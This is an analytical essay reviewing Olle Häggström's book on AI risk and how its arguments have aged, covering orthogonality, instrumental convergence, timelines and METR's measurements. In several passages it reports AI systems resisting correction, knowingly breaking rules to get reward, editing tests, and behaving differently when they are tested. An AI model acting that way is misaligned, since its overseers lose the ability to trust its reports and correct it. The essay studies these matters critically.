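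The solution Bostrom seemed most inclined to favour was Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which the machine would pursue what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends I*, wondered whether human values can be made coherent at all. He imagined everyone lying motionless on life support while electrodes gave them constant pleasure. Nearly everyone would reject this future because it leaves nothing to strive for. But if we have something to strive for, we lack something worth having, and a future that included it would be better. The same reasoning applies to that better future, and so on, perhaps until we are back at the electrodes, in which case not even a superintelligence could offer us a future we would accept.

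A reader replied that we may value the whole sequence of choosing a goal, struggling and succeeding, which no single stage can replace. This seems right, and it removes much of the paradox. As the reader admitted, it also makes human values more complicated and therefore harder to program.

In *Superintelligence odds and ends III*, Häggström (2014) agreed with Bostrom that a breakthrough would be terribly dangerous, and tended to think that slower progress would usually be safer. He had nevertheless worked on two projects ultimately aimed at creating an AGI. He defended this by arguing that the pace of AI progress matters relative to the pace of work on the control problem, and that by joining the field he could raise the tiny share of its researchers who cared about control. He conceded that he might be deluding himself. Bostrom had also discussed an argument, borrowed from Eric Drexler,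 that a large research effort should start early because society will prepare only when it sees one. Häggström was very uneasy about choosing what to say in public for its effect.

Steven Pinker, whose definition of intelligence Bergström preferred, thought the problem was imaginary. He wrote in 2014 that predictions of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Häggström (2019) notes that the book answers him on pages 116 and 117. The two met in Brussels on 19 October 2017, at a workshop that STOA (2018), the European Parliament's panel on science and technology, describes as a debate on AI and rational optimism. Pinker gave the opening lecture, and Häggström was one of four speakers who responded.

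According to the report Häggström put on his blog four days after the event, Pinker made four points. He said that the public already has nuclear war and climate change to worry about, and that a third threat might make people give up. He added that the millennium bug had not caused a catastrophe. He thought nobody would be stupid enough to give a machine bad goals, or to program it to preserve itself at all costs. He also said a machine might just as well turn out to have a female psychology, with no wish to dominate. Häggström answered that keeping quiet about a threat only makes sense if the threat is not real, and that people need to find out whether it is. The remark about self-preservation annoyed him, because about twenty minutes earlier he had explained why a machine might acquire that goal without anyone programming it in. He thought asking whether a machine would be male or female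 made almost as little sense as asking the sex of the next planet astronomers discover.

The published proceedings of the meeting quote Pinker as saying that the way to avoid a paperclip disaster is "don't build such stupid systems!" This is reasonable, since companies do not profit from machines that ruin their owners. But companies usually learn what is stupid by making mistakes, and Häggström argues that trial and error is not good enough when one mistake could be the last. The disagreement is therefore about whether people would notice faulty goals while they could still correct them. They might not, Häggström suggests, if the machine resisted correction, but he does not estimate how likely this is.

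Pinker was still unconvinced in 2023. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people who worry about AI build a long chain of abstract reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". This is a better objection than the one about alpha males, because the paperclip story depends on every one of its steps.

### Instructions and desires

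Bergström, who doubted that Deep Blue could come up with anything really new, extends the point to robots. He argues that even when a robot "chooses" an instrumental goal, it is following its program. Searle reached a similar conclusion in a 2014 essay. He granted that a person could program robots to kill everyone in sight, but he dismissed the idea that superintelligent computers might decide to do so themselves, because a machine without consciousness has no beliefs, desires or motives.

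In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, a post on his publisher's blog, Häggström accepts Searle's premise for the sake of argument. Searle admits that a computer could in principle duplicate everything a human brain does outwardly. Such a duplicate would contain structures that function like desires, which Häggström calls "z-desires" (z for "zombie"). If a person can come to want Manchester United to win the league, the duplicate can come to z-want it, and it could also come to z-want to wipe out humanity.

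His other example is a chess program that assigns values to positions and tunes those values by playing many fast games against versions of itself and keeping whatever wins. It may come to give a high value to certain pawn structures combined with two rooks on the c-file. It will then tend to move both rooks there, although no programmer told it to. The opponent faces the same moves whether this tendency is a desire or only a z-desire.

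The chess example is Häggström's best reply to any of his critics. It refutes Searle's argument and shows that a machine can follow its program and still do things the programmer did not foresee. In 2017 Häggström made the same point against the science writer Michael Shermer, who had argued that computers lack the emotions that make people dangerous. A heat-seeking missile turns towards its target without feeling aggressive. But the chess example doesn't show how far the surprises can go. The program finds new uses for its rooks but never makes a move off the board. Part of Bergström's objection therefore still holds, because what a machine can come up with depends on which actions it can consider.

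The dispute over the Chinese room is separate, because one can agree with Searle about understanding and still worry about the paperclip machine. Häggström claims on page 71 that if Searle memorised all the rules, he would have a kind of split personality, one half of which knew Chinese. Bergström finds this unreasonable. If a grandmaster dictated his every chess move, he says, he would still be a terrible player following instructions and would not acquire a second self who played like a grandmaster. He therefore sides with Searle about understanding.

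### Whether goals stay fixed

Bergström doubts that ordinary people have any final goals, and says that if they do, they seem able to change them more or less at will. Karlsson turns this into an objection in Debunking Denialism. He says that people clever enough to question their purpose in life sometimes change it radically, and asks why a machine couldn't do the same. He imagines an AGI whose final goal is to guard nuclear missiles, but which realises that they are a dumb idea, rewrites its own code and shoots them all into space.

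Häggström argues that a machine can judge a proposed new goal only by its present one. A paperclip machine deciding whether to switch to preserving ecosystems would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips. Usually that means keeping its present goal. Bostrom lists some exceptions, such as when others will make a deal only with an agent that has verifiably changed its goals. Häggström adds blackmail. In his example, a stronger machine offers to build a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise, if the paperclip machine adopts the new goal, and threatens to destroy every clip it finds if not. The paperclip machine agrees at once, because that way there will be more clips.

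The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why such an intelligent machine couldn't simply see that paperclips are not very important. Häggström replied that if the machine changed its goal for that reason, making paperclips had never been its final goal. This reply makes it true by definition that a machine wouldn't abandon its final goal this way. It leaves open whether real machines would have final goals in this strict sense, and humans, the only highly intelligent beings we know of, apparently don't.

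Human behaviour also casts doubt on the convergent means. *AI prediction case study 5* observes that Omohundro cites people's desire to improve themselves as evidence, but that many people lack this desire. Some reject high-powered careers, and the Puritan John Cotton thought that learning made a person fitter to serve Satan. The theory must therefore assume either that superintelligent machines would differ from many humans, or that those humans would also acquire the drives if they became superintelligent. Philosophers have since tried to check the reasoning formally. The draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* finds that rational choice favours only part of Bostrom's list of means, and that this supports his prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* argues that the leading attempts to prove that artificial agents will seek power face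 five challenges.

### Moral truth and two meanings of "intelligence"

Häggström looked for weaknesses in the theory himself. *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) examines goals that refer to themselves, Max Tegmark's challenge from physics, the messiness of human motives, and moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. He found the criticisms "far from conclusive" but called for caution about the theory's predictions and for more rigorous foundations.

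Moral realism matters because a superintelligent machine might discover the moral truth and act on it. Häggström does not believe in objective moral truths (p. 228), partly because he sees no empirical evidence for them. Bergström replies that Häggström should expect this lack of evidence, since he also holds that moral claims are not empirical. Bergström asks whether Häggström, a mathematician, has empirical evidence for mathematical truths. This is a good reply, so the lack of empirical evidence is not enough to dismiss moral realism.

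In 2021 Vincent Müller, who had run the expert survey with Bostrom, and Michael Cannon argued that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would be out of human control concerns general intelligence, which covers everything people can think about, including ethics. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal concerns instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at reaching goals. A machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and see that killing everyone for paperclips is wrong. Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligence built to win at Go. Supporters of the risk argument expect it to think of bribing its opponent or exterminating humanity, but not to realise that extermination is bad, and Müller and Cannon ask why its thinking would be limited in this way.

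Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the machine can consider all of these thoughts without accepting them. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. The Go machine's measure counts only games won, so by that measure it is false that killing everyone is bad when it makes no difference to the number of wins. The machine therefore rejects the claim because it is intelligent. It may fully understand that the killing would break the Ten Commandments or cause suffering, and still have no reason to care.

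This argument holds only if the machine is not bound to respect some other standard. The alternative, which Häggström calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent who knows them will act on them. He is sceptical, but he admits that his reply to Lindenfors was somewhat circular, because it assumed that a machine can have a stable final goal of any kind. Stuart Armstrong suggested to him that a middle case might also exist, in which machines' goals drift towards a handful of end points. Designers would then have to start a machine on a path towards a good one.

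Even a superintelligence that acted on the moral truth would not guarantee our safety. If the moral truth were that pleasure should be maximized, the machine might turn all matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom proposed a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the machine would use the other hundred billion or so galaxies to produce pleasure.

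Häggström concludes that the tall order lowers the risk without removing it, since nobody can be sure of it. That is correct, but it does not tell us how large the remaining risk is. The best-supported part of the argument is the claim that a highly capable machine could have a worthless goal. Müller and Cannon's objection does little to weaken this claim, because skill at planning does not rule out having such a goal. Instrumental convergence is plausible for a machine with one fixed, open-ended goal, but much less certain for a machine whose motives are as muddled as ours. The premise that a superintelligence would escape human control is weaker still. Häggström's theory gives such a machine a reason to resist control, but its success would depend on how far its abilities exceeded ours and what precautions people had taken. The book offers little more than examples on either point.

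## How the book's judgments have aged

In November 2025, Häggström wrote in *Announcing "Crunch Time for Humanity"*, the first post of a new newsletter, that parts of the book had aged reasonably well but that the chapter on AI was "very much out of date". He did not say what in the chapter was out of date, but his later writing and the progress of AI since 2016 show much of what is.

### From decades to months

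On the newsletter's introductory page, Häggström recalls that in 2016 he was agnostic about which of the book's technologies would matter most. AI seemed somewhat abstract to him because he thought the great transition was most likely at least decades away. His estimate began to shrink from about 2019. In early 2023 he came into contact with Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and realised that he had to take timelines of years seriously. In *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga*, a talk he gave in Lund in May 2025, he ranked AI above climate change as the largest and most urgent question facing humanity (Häggström, 2025).

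That August, in his essay on the ethics of risking everything, Häggström judged current risk levels to be "well into the realm of double-digit percentages". In the book, his argument for caring about extinction relied on Parfit and the generations who might never be born. By 2025 he considered this an impractical detour, since a machine that might kill everyone by 2030 threatens people who are already alive. If the risk is anywhere near 10 per cent, he is right, and Munthe's comparison with Pascal's Wager loses most of its force. But this depends heavily on the percentage, and Häggström argues that the risk is real without showing how he arrived at a number.

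In the same essay he discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's name for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI. Aaronson put his own at 2 per cent. Häggström does not reveal his, but he warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be

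0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49.

Critics have accused Häggström of shouting that we are all going to die. He answered in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* (May 2026) that people who buy fire insurance do not claim that their house will burn down. He thinks there is a real risk that AI will wipe out humanity by the early 2030s or sooner, but does not say it will. He sees three ways we might survive. A technical obstacle could stop progress before machines can overpower us. Alignment, which means giving powerful AI goals that fit human values, could turn out to be much easier than expected. Or a moratorium could halt the race to superintelligence until someone can guarantee that it is safe to go on.

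He argues that people who oppose a moratorium are implicitly betting on an obstacle or on easy alignment, and he asks them to say how confident they are. That is fair, but the confidence they need depends on how much risk they would accept. Someone with Aaronson's limit would have to be 98 per cent sure that humanity would survive without a moratorium, while someone who expected enormous benefits from AI might accept 90 per cent. Opponents should therefore state both their confidence and the risk they would accept, and he should state the risk he would accept.

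Häggström shortened his timelines again in November 2026. In *Crunch time is now more than ever* (2026), he called for society to pull the emergency brakes almost immediately. He noted that Kokotajlo's group thought events were several months ahead of *AI 2027*, its scenario from April 2025. In that scenario, humans lose control of AI in late 2027 and die out in 2030. Six days later, in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, he repeated that enormous changes might come "within months rather than years", but added that nothing was certain.

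### A forecast that was hard to get wrong

Here Be Dragons forecast a good chance of human-level machines within a century. That is consistent with their arriving in 2030, in 2099 or never. If Häggström had meant 60 per cent by 2100, spread evenly over the years, he would have given only about 7 per cent to the first ten years, so very early success would fit his forecast and still surprise him. He remembers believing at the time that the transition was at least decades away, a much bolder claim that he has since abandoned.

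Surveys of experts are still consistent with the forecast. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI experts estimated a 50 per cent chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave an earlier date, 2040, but for the lower standard of doing most jobs as well as a typical person. The 2023 figure is now old, and Rendall and colleagues report that many people expect AGI within a decade. A few, including the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors in *Nature* in 2026, think it is already here.

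Measurements of what AI can do give a better idea of the pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models managed about an hour on METR's mostly software tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. This is strong evidence against Häggström's old expectation of decades for software work, but AGI would have to cover much more than software.

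### Machines that speed up AI research

When Häggström and Sumpter argued about the intelligence explosion in 2013, nobody had measured the feedback it depends on. METR tried to in 2026, when its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many test results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On that guess, AI would be making progress at Anthropic roughly 70 per cent faster (0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.7).

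If that is right, machines already do part of the work of improving machines, which speeds it up. Good predicted this feedback in 1965. Häggström had admitted in his 2025 essay that the idea of an intelligence explosion long remained "very idealized" and had only recently become better grounded in observation. He thereby conceded much of what Sumpter had said about the lack of a model.

Häggström quotes an extrapolation by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk. She reasons that about a year's worth of progress took AI from speeding up research modestly to roughly doubling its pace. At the new pace, the next doubling should take six months, then three, then six weeks:

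6 + 3 + 1½ + … = 12 months

This is the toy model from page 108, with one year instead of four. Cotra's version is better because its starting point comes from data, and because she calls the calculation naive and expects limits on software efficiency to end the process eventually. But the shrinking intervals are still an assumption, since METR estimated the current pace of progress and the series depends on how that pace will respond to further progress.

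Let the pace be the current rate of progress divided by the old rate, so it is now 2. Let one step be the progress that used to take a year, so the next step takes six months. How long later steps take depends on how much each step speeds up the next.

| What each step does | Pace after three more steps | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles the pace | 16 | 10.5 months |
| Raises the pace by 1 | 5 | 13 months |
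| Raises the pace by 1, up to a limit of 3 | 3 | 14 months |

Only doubling leads to infinite speed on a definite date. If each step adds 1 to the speed, the steps take 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, and so on. The total time grows without limit, so progress keeps accelerating but never becomes infinitely fast. Speed would be limited to 3 if machines could not speed up a third of the work, the bottleneck argument that Thorstad and Häggström both considered. METR's estimate fits all three cases.

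The estimate is also uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. At 1.1 there would be almost no acceleration to explain. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stressed that METR had observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns. This gives some support to the prediction of an explosion, but a bottleneck that takes effect at three times the old pace might not show up at twice that pace.

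### Goals that nobody wrote down

In the book, a programmer gives the machine a final goal and the machine works out how to achieve it. Developers build language models without entering a final goal. They first train a network to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which they score what the model does and adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

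According to Rendall and colleagues, this is worrying because training rewards a system's behaviour, but the reasons for that behaviour remain largely unknown, and many different goals can produce it. Suppose developers reward an agent whenever its code passes a set of tests. The agent might learn to write code that works, to pass tests by any means, or to please whoever is checking. Nobody could tell which it had learned until it got a chance to edit the tests.

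The book's examples now look dated. A machine that paralyses our faces because someone told it to make us smile is hard to take seriously when ordinary chatbots understand what people mean by such a request. Karlsson's remedy of capping the number of paperclips looks just as dated, because developers can put a cap in a model's instructions but can't write it into its motives. In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, Häggström (2026) grants that AI already knows a good deal about human norms, but replies that knowing them is different from endorsing them. He had answered Müller and Cannon in much the same way. The reply still works, but the practical problem has changed from choosing the right goal to finding out what goals the machine has learned, if it has any definite ones.

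AI agents have now acted against their developers' intentions outside thought experiments. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on security incidents in the summer of 2026, involving OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, as evidence that systems knowingly break rules to get reward. They add that advanced models can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. Häggström quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, as saying that in the previous six months there were many cases of AIs doing things they knew their users and developers did not want.

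These incidents support the book's general claim that a capable machine may do what its makers do not want. They are much weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, because an agent can break a rule to finish a task or get a better score without having a fixed final goal or a wish to survive. Even an agent with very confused motives might do the same. In 2025 Häggström cited both the older theory and the observed misbehaviour in support of a single claim about what superintelligent machines would be inclined to do. The misbehaviour shows that training is unreliable, but it does not show how far the theory applies to machines that acquired their motives through training.

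### The race between companies

In the January 2026 essay, Häggström attributed the change since the book to deep learning (the training of large neural networks), language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a furious race between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of others. The examples reviewers report from the book's chapter are older or imaginary: the ELIZA chatbot, programs bred by artificial evolution and a paperclip machine. The chapter's model of an intelligence explosion relies on faster chips.

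Häggström cannot fairly be blamed for leaving out ChatGPT, which nobody could have described in January 2016. Leaving out deep learning is harder to excuse, since Rendall and colleagues say it has dominated the field for at least a decade. The race between AI developers was also partly foreseeable. DeepMind's founders had explicitly set out to build superintelligence, and Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of an AI race in the same year as the book.

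Häggström's advice has changed accordingly. In 2016 he mostly asked for more research, including research on safety. By August 2025 he was calling for "fierce regulation", first in the United States and then through binding international agreements. The book called a blanket ban on AI unreasonable. He has not exactly reversed that position, because the moratorium he now wants would stop superintelligence but leave existing systems alone. Still, a moratorium goes far beyond funding research.

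In his 2025 essay, Häggström suggests several reasons why companies keep developing AI despite the risk. Their leaders may think that someone else will build superintelligence if they don't, or that it would be safer in their own hands. They may also be overconfident about alignment, and they face ordinary commercial pressure. He points out that they can't claim to be unaware of the danger, since Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent in 2023. Even if that estimate is far too high, it counts against Pinker's view that nobody would be stupid enough to build a dangerous machine, because it shows that people will go on building something they believe might end in catastrophe.

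### The sceptics' best case

METR's own tests provide the best argument against a rapid explosion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was worth choosing. If machines remain poor at such choices, human researchers will limit the pace of progress, and it will level off. However, Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

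Even some people who expect an explosion accept part of this. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) predicts superintelligence by 2030. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says that models lack basic learning abilities, which hurts their productivity, and that it is totally wrong to think GPT-6 can automate all office work. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away, and he changed his mind in about three months. Häggström has also changed his view quickly. Forecasts that can shift by years in one autumn are not very stable guides, though both men may simply be following the evidence.

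The forecasters Häggström quotes are also less independent than their number suggests. Häggström (2026), in *Porträtterad i Morgenbladet*, reproduces the opening of a profile from the Norwegian newspaper *Morgenbladet*. The profile says he has belonged for over a decade to a once obscure subculture of technologists, transhumanists, philosophers and effective altruists, who largely shaped the ideas that now dominate the AI debate. People who have shared assumptions for years may agree because of those assumptions, so another forecast from the group adds less evidence than an outsider's would.

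The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, goes much further. He says that nobody has any idea how to build superintelligence, that bigger language models won't be nearly enough, and that self-improvement is a trope from the 1960s. The age of the self-improvement idea is no argument against it. His point about larger models is more serious, but he wrote two months before METR reported its findings on Anthropic.

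Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, where Häggström also does research, makes a related argument. She says nobody can specify the operations a machine would need to perform to build something smarter than us, since anyone who could would already have built it. She concludes there is no rational basis for concern. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that her argument would rule out worrying about any technology that doesn't exist yet. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

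Häggström is right, and language models are an even better example, because their developers trained them successfully without being able to specify the operations they would learn. But he also repeats Nassim Nicholas Taleb's remark, quoted on page 9 of the book, that a Stone Age forecaster who could predict the wheel would already know how to build one. He takes this as a call for humility about forecasts, which should apply to a forecast of "months" too.

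Thorstad's objections have lasted better than Newport's or Hattiangadi's. Rendall and colleagues disagree with him about the danger, but they say his article, since published in *Philosophical Studies*, may be one of the two strongest pieces against an intelligence explosion. He argued that ideas become harder to find, and one year of fast progress at one company is too short to refute that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 2026 were low, though it thought the models might have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A sceptic can therefore accept METR's measurements, point to the models' weak judgment, and still doubt that catastrophe is near. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom by 2030, but a much weaker reason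 to ignore the possibility.

The political scientist James Fearon asked how anyone could define superintelligence constructively if, by hypothesis, we cannot currently conceive of it. In a recent reply, Rendall and colleagues argue that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, citing page 244 of *Here Be Dragons*. They give the example of viruses, which were hard to imagine before modern medicine, though biological warfare has turned out to be a real danger.
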